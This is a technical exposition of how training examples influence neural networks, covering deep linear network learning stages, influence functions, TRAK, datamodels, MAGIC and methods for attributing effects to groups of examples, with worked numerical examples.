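Saxe and colleagues solved the network's training by using the singular value decomposition to split the table of objects and features into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the objects, such as animals against plants, with the features that go with it. The mode's strength $s$ reflects how much of the table it explains. In hierarchical data, broad contrasts are stronger than fine ones.

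Starting from small random weights, each mode grows independently. If $a(t)$ is the size that a mode has reached at time $t$, then

$$a(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting size and $\tau$ a time constant set by the learning rate. Setting $a(t) = s/2$ gives the time at which a mode is half learned:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

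With $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final size at time 1.04, approximately, and a mode of strength 2 at about 1.90. In a single-layer model, both would reach half their final size at about 0.69, because all modes approach their final size at the same exponential rate.

The difference arises because the two layers' weights are multiplied together. Each layer's weights for a mode grow in proportion to the other layer's weights for it, so growth is very slow for a long time and then accelerates. Stronger modes accelerate sooner, so the network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

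The hidden layer follows the same order. Apart from an arbitrary rotation, the representation of object $i$ has one coordinate per mode, equal to $\sqrt{a(t)}$ times the object's position in that contrast. All the objects therefore start close together and split apart along the branches of the tree. The rotation is the same ambiguity that affects influence matrices in general. Saxe and colleagues found that two trained networks with different small starting weights had very different individual neurons but nearly identical hidden similarities. Two networks with large starting weights computed the same outputs, but even their hidden similarities differed.

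Learning in stages produces temporary mistakes. In a smaller example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls. It rises because the network at first represents the salmon and the canary only as animals, so the canary's ability to fly is partly extended to the salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never makes this kind of mistake.

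### Why dog helps sparrow and then harms it

Let $e_i$ be the error on object $i$, meaning the correct features minus the predicted ones. A training step on dog corrects the output weights in the direction of dog's error, and the correction reaches sparrow in proportion to their hidden overlap. To first order, the loss on sparrow falls by

$$\eta\,\big(h_{\text{dog}}^{\top} h_{\text{sparrow}}\big)\big(e_{\text{dog}}^{\top} e_{\text{sparrow}}\big)$$

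So the influence of a single step is how similarly the network represents the two objects, multiplied by how much their errors agree.

An example with round numbers shows both changes. The strengths are 6 for what all the objects share, 4 for animals against plants, 2 for mammals against birds, and 1 for dog against cat. The table gives the agreement between dog's error and the errors of three other objects, assuming each stage finishes before the next begins.

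| What the network has learned | Pine | Sparrow | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all objects share | −2 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Also animals against plants | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Also mammals against birds | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Also dog against cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the network gives every object the features of an average living thing. Dog and sparrow both need more of the animal features and fewer of the plant ones, so a correction on dog also helps sparrow. They need different corrections on the features that separate mammals from birds, but this difference has a smaller effect. Pine needs more of the plant features and fewer of the animal ones, so a correction on dog makes the network's output for pine worse.

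In the second row, the network gives both dog and sparrow the features of an average animal, half mammal and half bird. The error they shared is gone, but dog's output is still too birdlike and sparrow's too mammal-like. Because the hidden layer still represents the two almost identically, a correction that makes dog's output more mammal-like does the same to sparrow's.

The harm ends once the hidden layer has separated mammals from birds. By then the network no longer makes errors on that contrast, and the overlap between dog and sparrow has fallen from 1.25 to 0.75. The conflict is then between dog and cat.

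If we use the growth formula instead of treating each stage as complete, and keep the same starting size and time constant, dog's influence on sparrow turns from helpful to harmful at about $t = 0.94$. The harm peaks at about $t = 1.3$, just before the network learns to distinguish mammals from birds, when the mammal–bird mode has reached only 8% of its final strength.

Harmful influence in this network is therefore strongest when the network still represents two things together but their labels have started to require different outputs, as with the blue skies. So harmful influence does not mean that the network has learned to tell the two things apart.

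The change of sign also does not prove that features are changing. Suppose we freeze the trained first layer, reset the output layer to zero and train only the output layer. This fixes the features, so the overlap between dog and sparrow stays at 0.75. Broad contrasts have larger features than fine ones, so the output layer learns them faster, and dog's influence on sparrow still turns harmful, at about $t = 0.30$. The change of sign requires features that reflect the tree and errors that disappear for broad contrasts before fine ones. In the one-hot network those features had to be learned, but ordinary inputs might supply them from the start.

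Weak influence also does not rule out a learned representation. Dominé and colleagues varied the relative size of the two layers, measured by a number $\lambda$ that is zero when the layers are balanced and positive when the output layer is larger. At $\lambda = 20$, a mode of strength 2 has a squared size after training of about 20.2 in the output layer and only 0.2 in the first. The tangent kernel is nearly constant, and its entries between different objects are tiny compared with an object's entry with itself, but the small first layer is still organised by the family tree.

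Dominé and colleagues showed this with a transfer test. They added a new feature, trained the network to produce it for one object while holding the other weights fixed, and checked what the network predicted for the other objects. Networks with positive $\lambda$ extended the feature to related objects, but those with a large first layer and a small output layer did not. The prediction for another object depends on how much the two objects' hidden representations overlap relative to the length of the representation, so the small scale of the first layer does not affect it. An influence matrix computed on the original task would show almost no influence between objects in either network.

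### Testing the predictions by retraining

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, which Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, checked these dynamics with real training runs. Their network had 50 hidden units, no bias terms and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. It trained for 10,000 epochs, each a single step on all eight objects. They measured influence throughout training in three ways:

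- For the Bayesian influence function, they ran the sampling from each saved checkpoint.
- For the analytic solution, they reduced dog's weight in the data by 10% and followed the first-order effect on every mode.
- For leave-one-out retraining, they set dog's input and output to zero and compared the losses of the other objects at the same epoch.

All three gave similarly shaped curves, with peaks and changes of sign. The paper counts helpful influence as negative, so the signs here are reversed. Classical scores with damping also showed this pattern.

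The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues displayed the Bayesian scores for the sampling settings whose curves correlated best with leave-one-out retraining. The correlation varied smoothly across settings, so the match didn't depend on one lucky choice, but someone without retraining results would have needed another way to choose them. The analytic solution needed no such tuning, but it assumes that the network's modes line up with those of the altered data throughout training, which is approximately true when the starting weights and learning rate are small.

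The peaks in dog's harmful influence also matched splits in the network's hidden representations. Lee and colleagues mapped the objects in two dimensions, with similar representations close together, and traced each object's path during training. The paths split where the network separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dog from cat. Dog's harmful influence on a plant peaked at the first split, on a bird at the second, and on the cat at the third.

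Leave-one-out retraining measures the accumulated effect of dog's absence from the start of training, not the effect of a step at one moment. To get closer to the latter, Lee and colleagues removed dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting the gap at a different point in each run, and added up the change in the other objects' losses during the gap. Removing dog hurt cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. The critical period for sparrow came earlier. This is good causal evidence that the effect of an example depends on when the network trains on it, at least in a network this small.

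By the end of training, nearly all of this influence has disappeared. Sparrow has its own input, so the network eventually learns its features exactly, with or without dog, and the effect measured by leave-one-out retraining approaches zero for every pair of objects. An influence matrix computed only at the end would miss the earlier influence. Lee and colleagues raise a related worry about methods that add up an example's contributions over many checkpoints. If dog improves the network's predictions for sparrow early in training and worsens them later, the two effects can cancel. The total may still describe the net effect correctly, but it doesn't show the effect at each stage.

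The paper then reports peaks and sign changes in language models, and an experiment that gave certain data more weight at chosen moments.

### Two solutions in one cloud

Lee and colleagues had a more general reason to expect peaks, one that doesn't depend on the network being linear. Suppose the cloud of plausible weights is divided between two regions, $U$ and $V$, which represent an old solution and a new one. Let $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ be their shares of the probability, and $\mu_{i,U}$ the average loss on example $i$ within $U$. The law of total covariance then splits the Bayesian influence between $i$ and $j$ into two parts:

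$$\pi_U \text{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi_V \text{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi_U \pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

The terms with $\text{Cov}_U$ and $\text{Cov}_V$ average the influence inside each region. The last term comes from switching between regions. The product $\pi_U \pi_V$ is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a nine-to-one split and zero when one region has all the probability, so this term rises and falls as the network passes from one solution to the other. It is largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so a peak could identify the data responsible for a transition. The sign of the total can change if the influence inside one region differs from that inside the other, or if the switching term outweighs both.

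The two-region argument explains why influence may peak, but it fits the harmful peaks of the family-tree network poorly. Let $U$ be the solution that separates only animals from plants, and $V$ the one that also separates mammals from birds. With the strengths used above, moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the loss on dog from 0.75 to 0.25, and the loss on sparrow by the same amount. The product of the two changes is positive, so at an even split the switching term is +1/16, which is helpful. This term can never be harmful here, because learning a mode never raises the loss on any object. The harm between dog and sparrow must therefore come from the influence inside a region, which the argument does not specifically predict. The product of hidden overlap and error agreement explains this harm.

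Lee and colleagues acknowledge another gap. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the cloud shifts from a simple solution to a more complex one because more data makes the better fit worth the extra complexity. Gradient descent follows a single path and has no such cloud. In the family-tree experiment, all eight objects were present from the first epoch, so only training time could have caused the transitions. Treating training time as a growing dataset is an analogy, and nobody has yet derived one process from the other.

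### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Part of the solution also holds in ordinary networks. When a network ends in a linear layer and trains on squared error, that layer's contribution to the influence of a training step on one example on another is still exactly the overlap of their final hidden representations times the agreement of their errors. The earlier layers add their own terms. The formula for how the modes grow no longer holds, and different inputs are no longer guaranteed to start with nothing in common.

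How much the kernel of an ordinary network changes depends on the stage of training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) recounts measurements from 2020 which suggested that a nonlinear network's kernel changes quickly at first, and that training then becomes approximately linear. If that is right, fixed features could describe well how a network responds to small changes after the early phase, even if they describe poorly how it learned its representation.

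The attribution method *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) relies on the second of these. It replaces a trained classifier with its linear approximation at the final weights. Each example's gradient then becomes a fixed list of features, and the classifier becomes a logistic regression, for which a standard formula estimates the effect of leaving out an example. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection to keep the computation manageable, averages over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

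The TRAK paper tests its scores by training networks on 100 random halves of the training set and checking whether the scores rank the resulting outputs correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on a language task, TRAK did about as well as datamodels, which require thousands of retrained networks, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. Fixed features can evidently predict a lot about retraining if they are taken from the end of training.

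In the family-tree network, this final kernel would reflect the tree. Dog's hidden overlap at the end of training is 1.25 with cat, 0.75 with sparrow and 0.25 with pine. The kernel wouldn't show which distinction the network learned first, or that dog's influence on sparrow was ever harmful. It also combines what the inputs supplied with what training added, so a researcher would have to compare it with the kernel at the start of training to separate the two.

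Even then, the change in the kernel may not have been useful. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, point out that changes in representation can be harmful, as when a network forgets an earlier task, and that very different kinds of learning all count as "rich". They instead measured how easily the clouds of activations from different classes could be separated. In image classifiers, this measure tracked the degree of feature learning, and the shapes of the clouds went through distinct stages during training. Influence scores alone do not distinguish useful changes from useless ones.

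*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) questions whether networks with attention, the operation by which transformers mix information between positions, can reach the kernel regime. The study replaces attention with a simplified version that leaves out its exponential function. If the rows of $X$ are the training images, the simplified layer outputs $XX^{\top}X$, and an ordinary two-layer network processes the result.

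The layer turns the table of similarities between images, $G = XX^{\top}$, into $G^3$. This cubes every eigenvalue and therefore the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one. According to the theorem, the width needed to approach the fixed kernel grows with the sixth power of the original condition number. The original condition number is about 1,200 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, which puts the required widths above $10^{24}$ and $10^{29}$ units.

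These figures deserve some caution. The main step of the proof bounds how far the kernel can stray at a given width. This shows how wide a network must be for a guarantee, but narrower networks may not all fail. The bound also applies only at the start of training.

The measurements are also mixed. As the width rose from 16 to 4,096 units, the distance between the trained attention network and its infinite-width limit grew from 10.3 to 43.4 on MNIST and from 3.7 to 12.6 on CIFAR-10, while the distance for a plain two-layer network shrank. But at the largest width on CIFAR-10, the plain network was still 56.9 from its own limit, compared with 12.6 for the attention network.

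Minoza and colleagues then tested how stable the influence scores were. They took the 10% of training images with the most helpful scores, made small changes to them designed to mislead the network, and counted how many scores changed sign. With ten classes of digits, 28.9% of the scores changed sign in the attention network and 3.3% in the plain one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 19.1% and 3.1%. When the networks only had to separate cars from planes, the figures were similar (14.0% and 15.5%), which they attribute to a lower condition number for those images.

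They interpret the instability as a result of staying outside the kernel regime. Their design allows a simpler explanation, because the attention layer takes the entire training set as its input. Changing one image therefore changes the features of all the others, which could make the scores unstable even if the network had learned no features. The layer also has no trainable weights, although an extension of the theorem covers versions that do. With the exponential function restored, the network's kernel collapsed until all images were identical under it, and the distance from the infinite-width limit fell almost to zero.

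TRAK's linear approximation is taken at the trained weights and only has to hold near them. A network can meet that condition at the end of training even if it was far from the kernel regime for most of it. Minoza and colleagues conclude that influence scores for transformers lack a theoretical foundation because, in their view, methods such as TRAK assume a nearly constant kernel throughout training, but TRAK's approximation doesn't require this.

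## Retraining experiments: from single examples to groups

An influence score predicts what would happen if someone changed the training data, so the natural test is to change the data and train again. This is difficult because training is partly random, and one example's effect can be too small to distinguish from that randomness. Global structure also concerns groups of examples, and the effect of removing a group may differ from the sum of its members' separate effects.

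### Noise between runs

A training run starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Suppose the loss on a test image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one training image raises the average loss by 0.001. Estimating that effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it.

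Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the error of a prediction into two parts. Let $f$ be the loss after one training run on the altered data and $\hat f$ the predicted loss. Averaged over the random choices in training,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term, because the second comes from differences between training runs on the same data.

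Mlodozeniec and colleagues include these differences in what they try to predict. They treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of networks, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out of training. The change can be in the mean of some output, its variance, or the whole distribution, which they measure by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other).

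These measures can rank training points differently. In a small regression problem, deleting one point shifted the mean prediction most, while deleting another changed the distribution of predictions most. The second deletion shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so a score based only on the mean would rank that point too low. For a network trained on handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images that affected the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

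Influence functions often agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues blame much of this on noise. Deleting one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of training outcomes, so detecting the change takes many runs. Bae and colleagues had argued in 2022 that influence functions don't estimate the effect of retraining, but how the existing network would respond if it had to stay close to its current state. Both explanations could be right, and retraining without the noise would help to separate them.

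Ilyas and Engstrom ran such an experiment, fixing the network's initial parameters and the order of the data so that the result of training depended only on each example's weight. They call this single-model attribution, because it concerns what would have happened to one particular network. The variance term is then zero, and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

The MAGIC method computes the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each training example's weight. It works backwards through the training run, calculates how much each example in a step's batch affected the final loss through that step, and adds up each example's contributions across steps. It doesn't need an inverse Hessian, and training doesn't have to reach a minimum.

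To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. They used the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across many subsets, averaged over test examples. With 1% of the data missing, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance.

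First-order predictions can work very well for neural networks if the derivative is exact and the noise is removed. The comparison is a little unfair to TRAK, an existing method, because TRAK averages over several networks and the test measured predictions for a single run. MAGIC's accuracy also fell as the share of deleted data rose towards 20%, as expected, since it relies on a slope measured at the full dataset.

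To compute a whole influence matrix, MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. Covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. But MAGIC then can't measure the influence of data in those first steps, when a network may be learning its broadest distinctions.

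### Fitting a datamodel

A datamodel averages out the noise over many training runs. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They recorded each network's margin on every test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class.

They then fitted a separate linear regression for each test image. Its inputs are 50,000 ones and zeros that record which training images a network saw, and its output is the predicted margin:

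$$\text{margin} \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

Here $S'$ is the random half, and $\theta_i$ is the weight of training image $i$, positive for a helpful image and negative for a harmful one. The regression penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted the outputs of new networks less accurately than a penalised one fitted to 10,000.

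Stacking the datamodels for all test images gives an influence matrix that comes entirely from retraining. The regression uses no gradients, no Hessian and no information about what the images show.

On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks for each half. Pooling many test images raises this correlation because some images are easier than others in every network. For individual test images, a datamodel fitted to 100,000 networks achieved an average rank correlation of 0.32. Much of the difference probably comes from noise in single runs.

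Random halves are also an easy test, because they always contain plenty of every kind of image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. They selected some groups by datamodel weight and others by influence functions or similarity to the test image. The predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs.

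The datamodels also showed that some predictions depend heavily on a few training images. For about half of the test images, removing about 200 to 250 well-chosen training images, at most 0.5% of the data, was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Ilyas and colleagues estimated these numbers for 300 test images and confirmed by retraining that the removal worked for more than 90% of them.

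### Principal components as groups of images

Ilyas and colleagues then looked for patterns across all the datamodels by scaling each one to length 1 and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each component is a pattern of weights over the training images, and each test image has a position along it.

The images at each end of a component usually shared a visible feature, such as a pose or a combination of colours. The two ends had either the same feature and different labels, or the same label and different features. The same kind of opposition appears in the influence matrix of a much simpler model, but here it comes from hundreds of thousands of retrained networks.

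To check that the components reflected more than visual resemblance, Ilyas and colleagues picked three of the first 50 at random. For each, they retrained without the training images that had the largest positive weights and, in separate runs, without those that had the largest negative weights. They measured the margins of the 100 test images nearest each end of the component. Removing the positive images lowered the margins at the positive end and raised them at the negative end, and removing the negative images did the reverse. The effects grew with the number of images removed, while the average margin over the whole test set barely changed.

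In these networks, the global patterns predicted the effect of removing a large group of training examples. The result also shows that an average over the test set is a poor guide, because large gains at one end of a pattern can cancel losses at the other.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the networks represent internally. The components come from datamodels that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to retrained networks, so an accurate datamodel should predict what happens when its most heavily weighted images are missing. The result confirms that the predictions extend to these groups, but doesn't show that a network has an internal feature for each component.

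The variation among the datamodels was also spread across many directions. The first 500 components explained only half of it, whereas ten directions explained at least 90% of the variation in the last hidden layer of a single trained network. Networks with a fairly simple final representation can evidently depend on their training data in many different ways.

### Comparing learning algorithms

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, used the same analysis to compare two ways of training on the same data. They fitted datamodels for both training methods and scaled each to length 1. If $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ are the two datamodels for one test image, then

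$$\theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)\top}\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

is the part of the first that does not point along the second. The principal components of these remainders are patterns of training images that matter to the first method and much less to the second.

Shah and colleagues looked at the test images most closely aligned with each component, guessed what they had in common, and then added that feature to other images. In one comparison, they trained classifiers of living things with and without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images). The images for one component showed spiders on webs. Overlaying a web on random images raised the average confidence in "spider" by 11 to 15 percentage points for networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point for the others. The images for another component showed salamanders with yellow spots. Adding such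 spots raised the confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without it.

In a second comparison, Shah and colleagues trained networks to tell land birds from water birds. Adding a yellow patch raised confidence in "land bird" by 12 points in networks trained only on the bird photographs, but lowered it in networks first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Adding a human face raised that confidence by up to 4 points after ImageNet training and had almost no effect otherwise.

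These experiments change the input and measure how a network responds, so they give more evidence about features than retraining does. They support the idea that researchers can use patterns of influence to find features that networks use. But a person still had to guess the feature from a set of pictures, and several descriptions can fit the same pattern over training images. Adding a yellow patch is a good test of whether yellow matters, but it can't establish that the component represents only yellow.

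### When single effects do not add up

A linear datamodel and a sum of influence scores both assume that each example has a fixed effect, whatever else is in the training set. This assumption fails for the single-weight classifier trained on 100 images of blue sky. The classifier predicts a plane with probability 0.6 because 60 of the images contain one. Influence functions predict that each plane image removed from the training set lowers this probability by 0.004.

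| Planes removed | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Actual fall per plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.429 | 0.006 |
| 60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.01 |

The actual probabilities are 59/99, 30/70 and 0/40. The linear prediction is nearly perfect for removing one plane and badly wrong for removing all 60, because each removal leaves fewer images, so the next one changes the probability more.

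The linear prediction can be exact for a group whose examples push in both directions. If we remove 30 planes and 20 images without a plane, the probability stays at 30/50, or 0.6. The separate effects also sum to zero, since $30 \times (-0.004) + 20 \times 0.006 = 0$, because the helpful and harmful influences cancel. The size of a group is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the linear prediction will be. Similar examples that all push the same way are harder to predict, and a cluster in an influence matrix usually consists of such examples.

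### Redundancy

In the sky example, a single plane accounts for less than half of its share of the total effect. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a classifier copies the label of the most similar training image, and its training set contains two copies of one photograph. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining would give each an effect of zero, even though deleting both may change the classifier's answer.

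Ilyas and colleagues use images of a plane against a blue sky to explain why this matters for datamodels. If each network is trained on nearly all the data, its training set always includes many such images. The output on a new one then hardly varies between networks, so the regression gives each training image a weight near zero, even though together they matter a great deal. When each network is trained on only a small part of the data, most of these images are sometimes missing at once, and the regression can divide their joint effect among them.

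Small subsets, by contrast, make the effects of small groups harder to detect. A test image may depend on only two or three unusual training images, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the many other images missing at the same time. Ilyas and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated regression with overlapping subgroups. Datamodels fitted to small subsets better predicted the effects of large subgroups, while those fitted to large subsets did better on small subgroups.

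The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. A sky classifier trained on any 50 of the 100 images outputs the share of planes among those 50. Replacing an image without a plane with one that has a plane always adds 1/50 to the output, so a linear datamodel for subsets of 50 would be exact. For subsets of 10, the same replacement adds 1/10. Linear datamodels can therefore be very accurate at one subset size even when effects do not add up across sizes, and the clusters a researcher finds may depend on the size chosen.

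### Correcting the sum

Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang tested influence functions on groups of training examples in *On the accuracy of influence functions for measuring group effects* (2019). According to Rubinstein and Hopkins's *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), the summed scores in logistic regressions usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, but they correlated strongly with the actual effects and ranked the groups well. Koh and colleagues left open the question of why this happened in so many settings.

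Rubinstein and Hopkins trace much of the underestimate to the Hessian, which changes when an example is removed, while the classical formula keeps using the Hessian of the full training loss. A more accurate method takes one Newton step on the loss that remains after the removal, but this requires inverting a new Hessian for every group. As a compromise, they compute the Newton step for each example separately and add the results.

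For the numbers 1, 3 and 8, the rescaled formula gives the exact shift in the mean when 8 is removed, while the classical formula underestimates it. Removing both 1 and 3 shifts the mean by +4. The classical formula predicts +4/3, and the rescaled formula predicts +2, half the true shift. The rescaled formula accounts for the curvature lost when each number is removed by itself, but not for the fact that removing both leaves only one number. A Newton step for the pair gives the correct shift of +4.

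In logistic regression, the rescaled score is the classical one divided by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which measures how much of the curvature in the example's direction comes from that example. If most examples have similar leverage, their classical scores are too small by about the same factor. The sums of these scores are then too small but still rank groups correctly, which would explain what Koh and colleagues observed.

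Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled scores closely matched the actual effects in nearly all cases. In a dataset of cats and dogs, the classical scores did not even rank the groups correctly, because the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the group was chosen. All the models were logistic regressions on fixed features, so the tests did not cover feature learning. The supporting theorem also assumes that different examples overlap little, which is least likely to hold for tight clusters. Its error bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed.

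Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in a group. Let $u_i = H^{-1} g_i$ be the predicted shift of the weights when example $i$ is missing, and let $H_j$ be the Hessian of the target's loss. The predicted rise in that loss after removing a group $S$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \text{influence}(i,j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a \in S}\sum_{b \in S} u_a^{\top} H_j\, u_b$$

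If the target's loss curves upwards, two examples that shift the weights in the same direction add to the second term, and two that shift them in opposite directions subtract from it. Removing several similar, helpful examples therefore raises the loss by more than the sum of their scores predicts. Adding the same examples instead reverses the sign of the first term but not the second, so the loss falls by less than the sum predicts.

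In the sky example, removing 30 planes raises the loss on a plane by 0.34. The first term predicts a rise of 0.20, and the pairwise term adds 0.03. Most of the remaining error comes from the shift of the weight, which the formula still treats as linear. It predicts a shift of −0.5, but the actual shift is −0.69. In 2020, Basu, You and Feizi proposed a correction for the shift. When Heo and colleagues tested it, the results were unstable, and combining it with the pairwise term either changed little or made the predictions much worse.

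Heo and colleagues compared the estimators on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small convolutional network. They formed groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch without them. The pairwise term gave the best rank correlation with the actual effects in all six cases, improving on the plain sum by up to 0.67. On the harder combinations, the plain sum had almost no correlation with the actual effects.

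Heo and colleagues also averaged the pairwise terms between classes. The most positive values came from images of the same class, and the most negative from images that looked alike but belonged to different classes. They connect the negative pairs with examples that shape the boundary between classes. As with harmful influence, though, a negative pairwise term doesn't show that the model has learned the difference. The sky classifier also produces negative terms, even though it has no boundary between its two groups.

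Redundancy also makes selected training data less useful. Heo and colleagues chose about 13,500 examples from a pool of 270,000 to fine-tune Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate selection for each of seven tests. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Including the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the individual scores favoured a few classes so strongly that small selections left out others entirely.

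### Recent tests against real removals

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a direct leave-one-out test on a language model. Their method stores compressed gradients so that influence functions can handle large models. They used GPT-2 small and only 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and repeated each removal with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. They compared each of these runs with a run that used the same seed and all the data, which cancelled some of the noise. The test required 2,550 runs, 51 for each seed.

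The predicted effects had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses the gradients less. The scores are therefore informative about single examples, but they leave much of the ranking unexplained. Some noise remains even after averaging over 50 seeds, so even a perfect method would score below 1. The 0.40 isn't comparable with MAGIC's 0.97, which came from removing 1% of the data with all randomness fixed.

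Li and colleagues also compared different ways of scoring training passages in a larger test on random subsets of the data. The best version of their own method had a linear datamodeling score of 0.34, compared with 0.06 for gradient products without an inverse Hessian and 0.01 for similarity between the network's representations of the passages. A map of which examples a network represents similarly can therefore differ greatly from a map of which examples affect each other in training.

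*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates individual influences from measurements on groups. The idea is similar to finding which one of eight examples is responsible for an effect. We can number the examples from 0 to 7 in binary and form three groups, one for each digit, containing the examples with a 1 in that position. Each digit of the responsible example's number is 1 if the corresponding group shows the effect and 0 if it doesn't, so three measurements are enough instead of eight. If only a few of a million examples matter, a similar calculation can find them from far fewer than a million groups. The largest experiment in *STRIDE* used 1,000 overlapping subsets of about 11.4 million examples.

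The method simulates retraining on each subset instead of carrying it out. It keeps the network fixed and learns a small adjustment to the network's outputs for each subset, meant to improve predictions on that subset and leave others alone. A penalised regression, much like the one for datamodels, then divides the simulated effects among the individual examples. In the paper's tests on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method achieved the highest linear datamodeling score for attributing behaviour to pre-training data and was more than 12 times faster than the strongest competitor.

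The result is useful as a prediction, but it is weak evidence that influence is sparse or additive. The paper's introduction describes the adjustments as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but its method section says that training the adjustments requires no retrained models. The training objective also rewards adjustments whose effects add up across examples, and the regression favours solutions in which few examples matter. In the sky example, all 100 images matter, and a sparse solution would leave most of them out.

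## Maps of trained arithmetic and image networks

The loss kernel, a matrix of loss covariances, needs only one trained network, whereas a datamodel needs thousands of retrained ones. Adam and colleagues used the loss kernel to map datasets, placing two inputs close together if their losses rise and fall together. They first tried this on a small network trained on arithmetic, where they knew roughly what the map should look like, and then on a network that classifies photographs.

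### From losses to a map

The random walks around the trained weights are the same as for the Bayesian influence function, and they give a covariance $K_{ij}$ between the losses on every pair of inputs. Dividing by the spread of the two losses turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}$$

Without this step, a few inputs with very variable losses could dominate the matrix. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with classical influence scores, which repeatedly ranked the same few training images with huge gradients as most relevant, whatever the test image showed.

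Adam and colleagues then define the distance between two inputs as $1 - R_{ij}$. It is 0 if their losses are perfectly correlated, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly anticorrelated. In the single-weight model of the numbers 1, 3 and 8, the distance is 0.03 between 1 and 3, and 1.97 between 1 and 8.

UMAP, a popular algorithm for visualising complex data, arranges the inputs in two or three dimensions. It links each input to its nearest neighbours and searches for a layout that keeps linked inputs close together. Because only near neighbours count, an input with a correlation of 0 and one with a correlation of −0.5 are both treated as far away. The layout therefore shows very little about which examples oppose each other, and anyone studying harmful influence has to use the matrix instead.

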